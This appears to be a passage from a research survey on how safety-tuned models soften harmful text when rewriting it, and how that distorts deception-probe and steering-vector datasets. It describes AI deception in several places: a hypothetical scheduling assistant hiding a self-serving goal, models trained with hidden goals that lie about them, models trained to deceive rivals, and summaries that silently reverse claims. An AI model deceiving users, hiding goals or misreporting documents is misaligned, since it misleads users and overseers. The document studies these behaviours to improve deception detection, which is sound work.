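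Softening a text can remove the feature its label describes. In one original, a web user asked a question about HIV risk and addressed the reader with a homophobic slur. All three paraphrases kept the medical question, but two replaced the slur with "individual" and the third left it out. A general measure of similarity might rate these paraphrases highly because most of the sentence's meaning survived, but the slur was the only reason to include the sentence in a hate speech dataset.

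The experiment used one model from 2024 and didn't compare it with a version without safety tuning, so it measures the loss well but can't show whether safety tuning caused it.

Results for translation are more mixed. In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve the offensiveness of posts translated from Singlish, Singapore's informal creole. They gave GPT-4o mini example translations that people had written or chosen for their faithful tone. Raters then scored 200 new translations from 1 to 5 for how accurately they conveyed meaning and tone. Malay translations averaged 4.09, Chinese 3.83 and Tamil 2.49. The annotators described many of the Tamil translations as sanitized or emotionally flat, with softened insults and polite forms.

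Caution about harm is only one possible reason for the low Tamil scores. Singlish slang often has no Tamil equivalent, and the only two Tamil raters scored strictly. Even the reference translations, which people had written or selected, averaged just 3.30 in Tamil. The same model did well in Malay, so a general reluctance to reproduce insults can't explain the whole gap, although a model's caution may vary by language, as refusal rates do.

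*Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that training a safety-tuned model specifically to translate made it refuse toxic text less often, but toxicity became harder to detect in the translations for some languages with little training data. For summaries, the closest measurement is still Chu and colleagues', which is also affected by refusals and by what summaries omit to save space.

### Villains in role-play

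Role-play studies cover more models and include deceit and manipulation as well as abuse. In these studies, the model writes new dialogue instead of rewording a text, so applying the results to rewriters is an inference. But in both tasks, the model is explicitly told to produce something unpleasant and can produce a weaker version instead.

The largest such study is the Moral RolePlay benchmark. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, started from a collection of scenes from novels and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the characters into four levels: moral paragons, people who are flawed but good, egoists, and villains. They picked 200 characters per level, 800 in all. Each model under test received a character's profile and a scene, along with the instruction to perform as an expert actor. Another model then listed every lapse from the character and gave each a severity from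 1 to 5. The score was:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

D is the sum of the deductions, Dₘ is the largest single one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term adjusts for longer parts, which offer more chances to slip.

In one scene, Maeve, a queen and master manipulator, tries to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. GLM-4.6 wrote a battle of wits with "calculated smiles and subtle provocations." Its Maeve lost 4 points for one reckless move. In the version by Claude Opus 4.1, Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool," and he threatens to send her back "in pieces." This Maeve lost 5 points for cheaply giving away valuable information and 3 for snarling with rage. If she spoke six times in each version, the scores would be:

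- GLM-4.6: 5 − 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 + 0.15 × 6 = 3.5
- Claude Opus 4.1: 5 − 0.5 × 8 − 0.1 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 1.4

The Claude version is a caricature, with more open hostility and much less manipulation. Yi and colleagues report that models often made this substitution and suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more strongly than plain aggression.

Average scores across all the models fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop, 0.43, came between flawed but good characters and egoists, and moving from egoists to villains lowered the average by only another 0.09. So models had trouble even with characters who were selfish but not malicious. Letting a model reason before it answered didn't help. Across seven models that could answer with or without reasoning, villains averaged 2.59 without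 it and 2.57 with it. It also made almost no difference whether the model was addressed as the character or as an actor playing the character.

Yi and colleagues also averaged the penalties by character trait. Among villains, "Hypocritical" (3.55) and "Deceitful" (3.54) ranked highest on their list of difficult traits, which they attribute to a conflict with honesty training. The averages are limited evidence for this explanation. Only 26 villains were deceitful, and the 23 villains described as "Loyal" had a higher average penalty (3.74). Loyal moral paragons averaged 3.43, more than cruel villains, though loyalty doesn't conflict with safety training in any obvious way. Characters also had about six traits each, so the penalty for one trait partly reflects the others.

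### Safety tuning as the cause

Yi and colleagues blame safety tuning for models' lower scores at playing villains, but they didn't compare any tuned model with its base version. Their main evidence is that Claude models, which have a reputation for strict safety training, ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 at playing villains despite being near the top in general chat. But the other models' scores dropped about as much. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 lower on villains than on moral paragons, compared with 0.72 lower for Grok 4 Fast and 0.71 lower for Qwen3-Max.

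Several rival explanations are possible. Villains may be rare in the text that models learn from, and they made up only 2.6% of the characters in the source collection. But rarity doesn't fit the pattern well, because egoists scored much lower than moral paragons despite being more common in that collection (27.5% against 23.6%). The collection is only a rough guide to the models' training data, however. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) links the preference for prosocial roles to storytelling patterns in the training data, such as conflicts that end in insight or transformation. If that is right, a base model should share the preference. Scenes that call for scheming may also be harder to write, and a safety-tuned judge might mark down a convincing villain.

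Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the cause in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They compared versions of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B from just before and just after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favor the preferred one. GPT-4o judged how faithfully each version followed the profiles of moral and immoral characters.

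| Version | Moral characters | Immoral characters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 |
| After preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 |

After post-training, the model's fidelity to immoral characters fell by nearly half, while its fidelity to moral ones rose slightly. The two versions shared the same pretraining and the same judge scored both, so the change is hard to explain by villains being rare in the pretraining data or their scenes being harder to play. This is the best evidence that post-training can cause softening.

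The comparison leaves open how much safety training contributes to the gap. The earlier version wasn't a base model, because it had already learned from example conversations. Preference training also teaches much besides safety, and the comparison covers only one model family. On an average of three measures, which also included how human the characters seemed and how good the story was, the gap was 4.53 before preference training and 7.63 after, so more than half of it already existed. Jun and colleagues note that aversive material may be harder to write regardless of training.

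They also checked whether the judge was simply rewarding niceness. At each token, they computed the model's scores for possible next tokens twice, once with the full profile (z_full) and once with the immoral parts removed (z_clean). They then exaggerated the difference:

z = z_full + α(z_full − z_clean), with α = 1

The amplification method made the characters nastier, yet the fidelity score for immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38 on Qwen3-8B. A judge that favored niceness should have scored them lower. The result also suggests that the model could write better villains than it normally did, since the method only amplified differences already in its own predictions. An instruction to stay in character helped much less, raising the average score for immoral characters from 18.88 to 19.70, compared with 22.57 for the amplification method.

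In another experiment, Jun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite moral characters' profiles to make them immoral, leaving only basic personal details unchanged. Qwen3-235B's average score for playing them fell from 38.06 to 15.89, which Jun and colleagues say confirms that immoral content causes the drop. But the same model scored 29.66 on characters who were immoral from the start, so something else must have made the rewritten ones harder to play. The new profiles may have clashed with the unchanged details, or Claude, which is itself safety-tuned, may have written the villains poorly.

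They also found that as scenes included more immoral characters, scores fell most steeply for the characters' goals and moral values, while scores for traits such as extraversion held up. If rewriters behave the same way, a rewrite might keep a manipulator's charm but remove the intent behind it, as happened in the bicycle example. The models also softened text that most safety filters would allow. Even after amplification, a safety classifier flagged under 0.7% of the immoral characters' lines.

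### Reframing on purpose

Some developers reframe harmful text on purpose. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this to change what a model reads during pretraining. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, then had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite harmful ones as podcasts, textbook chapters, conversations and other educational formats. The prompts told the model to keep the core ideas, explain why each sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. For pages scoring 4 or 5, they also created dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The rewriting produced over 100 billion tokens.

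In Maini and colleagues' example, the source is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It describes the three victims' bodies and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that it comes from a painful time and that racism was often behind such killings. The printed excerpt of the conversation still mentions the postcard and the lynchings but leaves out Duluth, the year, the number of victims and the souvenir trade.

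Reframing a text can also soften it. In an early attempt, Maini and colleagues asked for summaries that avoided explicit details and got "overly sanitized" results that left out important information. They recovered more of the facts by telling the model to rephrase ideas without eliminating any. A researcher could use that instruction for concept-preserving rewrites, but it protects the text's information, not its stance. The parent in the example could include every fact from the web page and still condemn the lynchings.

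The rewritten pages contained far fewer harmful phrases, but some remained because a warning has to include what it warns about. A keyword filter that checks for those phrases can therefore pass a reframed text.

A rewriter that mistakes harmless text for harmful text could also reframe the harmless half of a dataset, for example by adding warnings. When Maini and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B as a harm scorer, it gave 4 out of 5 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure."

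The reframing worked as Maini and colleagues intended. Their full method, which also included the refusal dialogues and other changes to training, cut the rate at which the pretrained model completed harmful prompts from 44% to 11%. This drop came before any safety tuning, so even a base model can have learned from its pretraining text to steer away from harm.

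## Rewriting lies and harmful intent

A reader can usually recognize an insult from its words, so comparing the source with the rewrite shows whether it got weaker. But whether a statement is a lie depends on the facts, on what the speaker believes and on what the speaker wants the listener to believe. "All your files are safe" can therefore be a lie in one conversation and an honest answer in another. A rewriter has to preserve how the statement relates to all three, and a check on wording or tone won't test that.

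### The parts of a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it. According to *Lying and Deception*, several philosophers deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. A study of deception can hardly omit that intention, though, because a speaker who doesn't want to be believed isn't deceiving anyone. Under the traditional definition, the statement doesn't have to be false. An assistant that wrongly thinks a backup failed is lying if it says the backup worked, even though the statement is true. Researchers often require falsehood anyway, probably because facts are easier to check than beliefs.

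With slightly fuller notes, the backup example shows all the parts. The notes read, "Last night's backup failed and yesterday's files are gone. If the customer finds out, they'll cancel." The assistant then replies, "All your files are safe." Each rewrite below changes one part.

| Part changed | Rewritten passage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Notes: "Last night's backup was slow but saved everything." | A true statement |
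| The belief | Notes: "No report yet on last night's backup." | A careless guess |
| The claim | Reply: "We work hard to keep all your files safe." | A vague reassurance |
| The concealment | Reply: "I'd like to say all your files are safe, but yesterday's are gone." | A confession |
| The motive | Notes: "Yesterday's files are gone. Send the standard reply." | A false reply that could be an oversight |

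A motive is often the reader's best evidence that the speaker meant to deceive, although a lie doesn't require one. Three of the five rewrites leave the reply unchanged, so a researcher who compared only the replies would find no difference in those three. The vague reassurance is no longer a lie, though it may still mislead the customer by being evasive.

Small losses add up across the lie's five parts. If a rewriter kept each part intact 95% of the time, independently, the whole lie would survive in only 77% of rewrites (0.95⁵).

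### False claims that come back true

Safety-tuned models often change false claims they are supposed to report. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which each document presented as the finding of a large study. In one pair, the study concludes in one document that infants should sleep on their backs, and in the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. Models summarized each document in one sentence, and a judge model decided whether the summary reported the claim as written. The judge's verdicts matched the majority view of five human annotators on all of a sample of 100 summaries.

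Every tuned model was less faithful to claims it disagreed with. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some summaries weakened "confirmed" to "claims" or inserted the word "falsely." Others reversed the claim without comment, as if a document stating that 2 + 2 = 5 were summarized as a study confirming that 2 + 2 = 4.

Tulu-3 70B, an open model with public versions from each training stage, reversed claims much more often after preference training. When it summarized documents containing misinformation or stereotypes, the share of summaries that reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that hedged rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. The share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%.

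Zahraei and colleagues also tested safety training more directly than the role-play studies did, by training Llama-3.1-8B with and without the safety-related examples in its training data. Removing those examples made summaries of the safety-related documents more faithful, by 2.2 points after the first stage of training and 7.5 points after preference training. It didn't improve faithfulness for false mathematics and other harmless errors, which models seem to correct because they have learned the right answers. A rewriter may therefore correct a lie because of safety training, factual knowledge, or both.

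A paraphrase leaves less room for changes than a summary does. When models were asked to extract the conclusion in the document's own words, the gap shrank for most open models but grew to 45.4 points for Claude Sonnet. The documents' formal style also mattered. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, 37% to 46% of each model's direct summaries were unfaithful. Hedging was the most common fault, and models almost never reversed a claim (2 of 4,592 responses, including those written after reasoning). Models may therefore be more likely to soften lies in casual dialogue than to correct them. Adding an instruction to report only what the document states helped most models but made five of fifteen less faithful.

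A paraphrase can also make a lie look more honest without changing any facts. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) used a text classifier that told true personal stories from made-up ones with 78% accuracy. They selected stories that it had classified correctly and with high confidence, then had Llama 3.3 paraphrase them using a prompt that didn't mention deception. After paraphrasing, the classifier labeled 35.4% of the made-up stories as true, but only 0.8% of the true stories as made-up. Selecting confident cases would produce some errors in both directions, so it can't easily explain such a lopsided result.

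Even with up to ten attempts and feedback after each, Llama made only 4.2% of true stories look made-up, compared with 52.2% for human participants. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training for honesty may be the cause, but they didn't compare Llama with a base version. They also measured the change with a text classifier, not activations.

The paraphrased stories were presumably still made up, but they had less of the style that the classifier associated with invention. If an activation direction responds to the same style, its scores will fall too, and rewording is meant to expose that dependence. But the scores will also fall if the rewriter has corrected the lie, so a researcher has to rule that out before attributing the drop to style.

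### A hidden goal

A rewrite can just as easily lose misaligned intent. Suppose a team asks a scheduling assistant to find a meeting time. The assistant's private reasoning is "I want Fridays free, so I'll say the room is booked," and it tells the team, "The room is booked on Friday. How about Thursday?" The assistant is acting on a goal the team doesn't share, and hiding that goal from them.

A rewriter could change the reasoning to "People here like to keep Fridays free, so I'll suggest Thursday," which makes the goal the team's own. It could have the assistant openly ask the team, "I'd rather keep Fridays free. Would Thursday work?" Or it could have the assistant think about its free Friday and then book the meeting for Friday anyway. All three versions mention a wish for free Fridays, so a search for the goal would find all three.

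Sometimes whether a text is deceptive depends only on who says it. One test in *Telling FIBS* (2026) used models trained to have hidden goals. Researchers asked each model 100 questions about its own goal, where a denial would be a lie, and 20 questions about each of six other models' goals, where a denial would be honest. The same denial, such as "No, I don't have that goal", could appear in both sets of answers, so a rewriter given only the text couldn't distinguish the lies from the honest denials.

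### False statements, instructed lies, strategic deception and role-play

Researchers use the word "deception" for several things that require different amounts of context.

| Kind | Example | What a reader needs besides the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The Sun orbits the Earth." | The facts |
| Instructed lie | A user orders the assistant to answer falsely, and it gives that answer. | The order |
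| Strategic deception | The assistant hides the lost files so that the customer won't cancel. | The facts, what the assistant knows, and its incentive |
| Role-played falsehood | The assistant gives that answer while playing an ancient astronomer. | The role, and whether the listener knows about it |

A false statement is the only one of the four that a rewritten sentence can convey by itself, and only if readers can check it from general knowledge. The other three depend on context, so a rewrite can preserve them only if it also keeps the order, the incentive or the role intact.

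These kinds of deception also differ inside a model. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios that either ordered it to deceive or only gave it a reason to. Luikham computed a direction for each setting from the model's replies and compared the two by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. The directions were related but far from identical, with a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication (making something up) and 0.435 for omission (leaving something out), against 0.011 by chance.

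Probes trained on instructed deception still separated honest from deceptive replies in the uninstructed scenarios with 89% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. Probes that also had to identify the type of deception did much worse when trained on instructed cases, recognizing only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions. Those trained on uninstructed cases recognized all the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions. These results come from one model, and a judge model labeled the uninstructed replies.

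A rewriter could easily turn one kind of lie into another. If it changed "If the customer finds out, they'll cancel" to "Tell the customer that all files are safe," the assistant would be lying to follow an order rather than to protect its own interests. The reply would be just as false and blunt, and a judge might give it the same concept strength, but Luikham's results suggest that the activations it produces could still differ.

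### How instructed pairs place the concept

Many deception probes come from the instructed-pair design, in which the text being read isn't deceptive. Researchers insert the same cut-off true statement as the model's own answer, once after an honest instruction and once after a deceptive one, and read only the statement's tokens. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, developed this design, and Bajwa and Poesio used it for the unfinished statement about Pluto described earlier.

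The words are identical, so any difference in their activations must come from the instruction. Researchers interpret this difference as the model's intent to finish the sentence deceptively, which goes beyond the data because the model never finishes it.

A rewriter would find nothing to soften in a statement about Pluto, but it could soften the instruction to deceive. That instruction is short enough to check by eye, though changing it affects every deceptive example at once. If "You are a deceptive assistant" became "You are an assistant who is sometimes inaccurate," the whole class would represent unreliability instead of deception. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the instruction's wording fixed.

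Bajwa and Poesio call a pair of examples context-defined if the answer is the same in both and only the situation differs, and content-defined if the answers differ. A rewriter could ruin a context-defined example by changing the situation, even if it left the answer intact. In a content-defined example, it would have to preserve both the situation and the lie.

### Turning one type of deception into another

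The exact wording of the instructions strongly affects how well a probe performs. For *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on instructed pairs, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance on Gemma 2 9B, where no other single choice explained more than 3%, and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. These shares depend partly on how widely the researchers varied each choice, and they varied the instructions a lot. Even so, a rewriter that reworded only the instructions could change a probe more than switching to different facts would.

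Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including white lies, evasion, concealment, partial truths and overt lies. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies and measured AUROC. This is the chance that a random deceptive example scores above a random honest one. A probe with generic honest and deceptive instructions averaged 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation sample, averaged 0.721, and picking the best type for each dataset gave 0.797.

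The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each winning probe using the same data on which they reported its score. But the choice wasn't just luck. When they split each dataset in half, the winning probe on one half also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. In a separate test on artificial examples of each type, the matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 types but ranked among the top three for only eight. Types matter, though the probes also share a more general signal.

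Specialized probes helped much more in some cases than in others. When the model had to convince a user of something false, the generic probe already scored 0.984, and a specialized one added almost nothing. When the model was under pressure to lie about well-known facts, the generic probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, while a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

Natarajan and colleagues also grouped the types by how closely the probes' scores agreed. Overt lies, partial truths and concealment fell into one group, while evasion, exaggeration and white lies fell into another. Probes for "counterfeit" deception, which involves made-up sources, matched neither. The backup lie could move between all of these:

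- **Overt lie:** "All your files are safe."
- **Partial truth:** "Your older files are all safe."
- **Evasion:** "Keeping files safe is our top priority. Is there anything else you need?"
- **Counterfeit:** "An independent audit this morning confirmed that all your files are safe."

If the grouping also holds for reworded texts, a partial truth would stay closer to the original lie than an evasion would. A cautious rewriter seems likely to produce one or the other, because neither states a falsehood. The counterfeit version is arguably a stronger lie than the original, but it could lower the score of a probe built for overt lies. So a change in the type of deception can look like a loss of strength, or hide a real one. No one has tested this on rewrites, and the groups come from one layer of one model.

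### Role-play and misleading cues

A rewriter can also present a lie as fiction or acting. Zahraei and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet reasoned before summarizing the false documents on safety-related topics, it treated 57.5% of them as fiction, parody or a hypothetical case. Whether a lie presented this way still counts as deception depends on the researcher's definition. Gupta and colleagues counted an actor rehearsing a deceptive line as honest, because the actor does not intend to deceive.

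von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, chose a different definition. For them, a model lies if it contradicts what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, even when it is playing a role. Their reason is practical: false information can harm users whatever produced it. Under this definition, adding a role to a lie doesn't change its label, while under Gupta and colleagues' approach it can. Researchers have to choose before they rewrite anything, or the same rewrite could be faithful in one row and a failure in another.

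The researchers collected 8,916 replies from three models to 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered each question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a citizen of the Star Trek universe. Most existing probes separated the true and false answers well. But each false answer came with a character prompt and each true one with an assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. They therefore placed both answers after the character prompt and tested the probes again.

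They then built tests in which the truth conflicted with another cue. In the compliance test, for example, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this rule, and the false answer, "[11]", followed it. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. AUROC is the chance that a probe rates a true answer as more honest than a false one.

| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
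|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first row shows an instructed-pair probe. A true statement made after an order to deceive also disobeys that order, so the probe may have learned to detect disobedience as well as intent from the "deceptive" class. This could plausibly explain its low compliance score. Natarajan and colleagues report a similar case, in which a model playing a Boeing spokesperson answered truthfully despite being told to protect the company. Their generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies classified it correctly.

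The new probe's training data included questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, so its perfect compliance score is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with the character prompt is more informative. But other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on compliance and on the two other tests of this kind, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

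Rewriting can unintentionally change whether an assistant is following instructions. If an assistant lies because it was told to and the rewriter deletes that instruction, the lie is no longer compliance. If the rewriter keeps the instruction but makes the answer true, the assistant is now disobeying. In both cases, a probe's score could change solely because compliance changed. The study also offers little guidance on softened lies, because its judge was instructed to filter out hedged answers, such as those containing "according to".

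Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why losing certain lies can be especially damaging. In a simple game, a model learns a secret value, either 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true value from the answer the game calls for, because they are always the same. With rivals they are always opposite, so for that probe:

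AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

For a Gemma-2-9B model trained to deceive rivals, the probe scored 0.006 for the truth on conversations with rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. It looked as if the model had lost track of the truth. But a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000, so the truth was still recoverable. (That probe also had about twice as many training examples.)

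The true answer and the required answer differ only in the conversations with rivals, which a cautious rewriter is most likely to refuse or change. If it turned the rivals into colleagues who deserved honest answers, the two answers would match in every remaining example, and Jayabahu's result suggests that a probe trained on those examples could fail on real lies.

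## What weakened text does to a measured direction

No published study appears to have measured how sanitizing text changes an activation direction. Doing so would require rewording harmful texts with a safety-tuned model, grading how much of the concept survived, and comparing the directions computed before and after. Simple arithmetic can still show how weakened texts should change a difference-of-means direction, because that direction is computed from averages. Experiments on datasets that researchers damaged in other ways offer a partial check.

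### The measured direction

Let u be the true concept direction, with length 1. Honest texts have mean activation μ⁻, and faithful deceptive texts have mean activation μ⁻ + u. A share p of the deceptive texts are sanitized rewrites, which keep a fraction r of the concept. If the rewrites also carry disclaimers, their activations move d units along a second direction, w. The direction w also has length 1 and is at right angles to u, so moving along it doesn't change a text's score on u. The measured direction is written m, because d is now a distance.

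An intact deceptive text then lies at μ⁻ + u and a sanitized one at μ⁻ + ru + dw. The mean of the whole deceptive class is:

μ⁺ = (1 − p)(μ⁻ + u) + p(μ⁻ + ru + dw)

Subtracting μ⁻ gives the measured difference of means:

m = (1 − p(1 − r))u + pdw

The first term is what remains of the concept, and the second is what the disclaimers added. The values of r and d can be averages, so the sanitized texts don't all have to be equally weak. The cosine between m and u, which ignores length, is:

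cos(m, u) = a / √(a² + b²), where a = 1 − p(1 − r) and b = pd

The table covers two levels of sanitizing, with and without disclaimers. In every row, the sanitized texts keep 40% of the concept (r = 0.4).

| Share sanitized (p) | Disclaimer size (d) | Concept part (a) | Disclaimer part (b) | Cosine with u | Angle from u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 16° |
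| 0.8 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.52 | 1.60 | 0.31 | 72° |

Pure softening shortens the vector without changing its direction. Even when 80% of the lies are weak, m still points exactly along u, at about half the length. A researcher who only ranks texts by their scores won't notice, because halving every score leaves the order unchanged. A researcher who steers with the vector will get about half the effect and can fix that by doubling the multiplier. Many researchers already rescale their vectors to a standard length, which also hides the only sign that the texts were weak.

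Disclaimers rotate the measured vector m, but with 30% of the lies sanitized and a modest disclaimer effect, the rotation would be too small to show up in most experiments. In the last row, m mostly tracks warnings. An intact lie scores 0.52 on that vector (m · u), while an honest text with a warning attached scores 1.6 × 2 = 3.2, about six times as much. The direction would still pass a test on more rewrites from the same model, since most of those lies would also include warnings.

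Softening also increases the turn that a disclaimer causes, because it makes the concept weaker relative to the disclaimer. If the rewrites in the last row had kept all of their deception (r = 1), the cosine would have been 0.53 instead of 0.31.

How realistic the last row is depends mostly on d, which nobody seems to have measured for a rewriting job. When d is 2, a warning moves the activations by twice the whole difference between honesty and deception. That could happen if the lies are subtle, since a warning conspicuously changes the subject.

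### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes linearity, so a text with 40% of the concept lies 40% of the way along u. This is doubtful when softening changes the kind of deception. Suppose a rewriter turns overt lies into evasions, and evasion has its own direction v, whose cosine with u is 0.5. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.4, the measured direction is 0.2u + 0.32v. Its cosine with u is 0.79, which means it has turned 38° away from u even though the rewriter added no disclaimers.

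*Harmfulness directions in Olmo* tracked the open model Olmo 3 7B through training and found that the directions for different kinds of harm stayed related but never merged into one. If deception works the same way, u is an average over several kinds of lie, and a rewriter that softens some kinds more than others will shift that average.

The formula also leaves out noise. Any mean computed from a limited number of texts is slightly off, and the error matters more when the vector is short. For example, an error of length 0.2 at right angles to u would turn a clean vector of length 1 by 11° but turn one of length 0.52 by 21°. By shortening the vector, softening can therefore let noise turn it further, and a researcher would need more texts to compensate. How many more depends on how closely the differences within pairs align. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*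 (2026) computed vectors from random subsets of a dataset and compared each with the vector from 500 samples. The vector stabilized with fewer samples when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions.

The formula also assumes that rewriting does not shift the honest texts. If a share h of them also receive warnings of the same size, the disclaimer term becomes (p − h)dw, which is zero when both classes receive warnings at the same rate. But a rewriter that adds warnings because a text is harmful will rarely add them equally to both classes.

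Rewriting also leaves traces of the model's own style in the text. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) subtracts the mean activation of back-translated text from that of the human originals to capture the difference between human and synthetic writing. A researcher who rewrites only the deceptive half of a dataset could accidentally build a similar difference into the direction. Rewriting both halves should remove most of this difference, but the model may then alter the honest texts as well.

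All of this applies to the difference of means. A probe fitted by logistic regression instead weights each component by how much it helps separate the classes, so it could rely on disclaimers more or less than these cosines suggest.

### Experiments with damaged datasets

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report the closest experimental evidence. They used contrastive pairs for six behaviors, such as power seeking and wealth seeking, to compute steering vectors for three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They then deliberately corrupted up to 40% of the 800 training pairs in three ways.

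In one version, Anderson and colleagues replaced some pairs with strings of random characters. A random pair contains none of the concept, so r = 0 and d = 0, and the formula predicts a shorter vector with the same direction, which is what they found. In another version, they swapped the labels within some pairs. A swapped pair contributes −u instead of u, equivalent to r = −1, so the vector should shrink to 1 − 2p of its length, or 0.6 when 20% of the pairs are swapped. They again found a much shorter vector and only a small change in direction. Steering got noticeably worse beyond 20%, partly because they kept the multiplier fixed. They note that this kind of damage might barely affect a method that adjusted the length.

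In the third version, Anderson and colleagues replaced pairs with examples of a different behavior, and this did turn the vector toward that behavior. In several cases the steered model also began to show the other behavior. They warn that this could go unnoticed, because steering toward the intended behavior still worked fairly well. Consistent disclaimers should turn the vector in a similar way, since they all push in roughly the same direction.

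Overall, steering still worked when 10–20% of the data was corrupted. This is only a rough guide for sanitized rewrites. A softened lie does less damage than a random string because it keeps some of the concept, but a cautious rewriter may soften far more than 20% of the texts. Successful steering is also a weak test of whether a direction is right, because Anderson and colleagues found in a warm-up experiment that they could rotate vectors within a fairly wide cone around the original and steering still worked.

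A robust average, which gives less weight to texts whose activations lie far from the rest of their class, repaired much of the damage. It often matched the clean vector with up to 30% corruption. However, it depends on the damaged texts being a minority. If 80% of the lies have been sanitized, the intact lies are the outliers, and a robust average could give less weight to the texts the researcher most needs.

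### A sound direction that fails its test

When a researcher uses rewrites to test an existing direction, sanitized text can make the direction seem less accurate than it is, though it can't change the direction itself. Suppose a direction scores every honest text 0 and every faithfully rewritten lie 1, and the researcher counts anything above 0.5 as deceptive. If 30% of the rewritten lies keep only 40% of the deception, they score 0.4 and fall below the threshold, so detection drops from 100% to 70%.

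The direction scored the weakened rewrites correctly, but the labels still described the original text, so the results can look as if the direction depended on the original wording. Researchers need control rewrites or separate grades of concept strength to tell these two explanations apart.

The size of the drop also depends heavily on the threshold and the metric. If the weak rewrites had kept 0.6 of the concept, all of them would have passed the threshold and detection would have stayed at 100%. AUROC would be 1.0 in both cases, since even the weak lies score above every honest text. Real scores overlap more. If scores varied around these values with a standard deviation of 0.3, detection would fall from 95% to 78% and AUROC from 0.99 to 0.94. Papers that use different thresholds or metrics could therefore disagree about how serious a failure the same rewrites are.

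A researcher who believes the false diagnosis may try to repair a direction that was working. The simplest repair is to lower the threshold to 0.3 to catch the weak rewrites. But honest texts that sound evasive might score 0.35, and they would then count as lies.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Rewriting can make this shortage worse, because a researcher who uses a safety-tuned model to produce variations of a few carefully checked lies may end up with many unchecked ones.

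### Token position

The effect of a disclaimer depends on which tokens the researcher reads. If a rewrite has 60 tokens and the model adds a 20-token warning at the end, the warning makes up a quarter of an average over all 80 tokens. A reading at the last token is taken inside the warning.

For an average, the consequences are easy to work out. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the standard formula for a linear probe that averages over tokens:

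score = (1/n) Σ (v · xⱼ)

Here v is the probe's direction, xⱼ is the activation at token j, and n is the number of tokens. A text's score is the average of its tokens' scores. If the 60 tokens of the lie average 1 and the 20 tokens of the warning average 0, the whole text scores 0.75.

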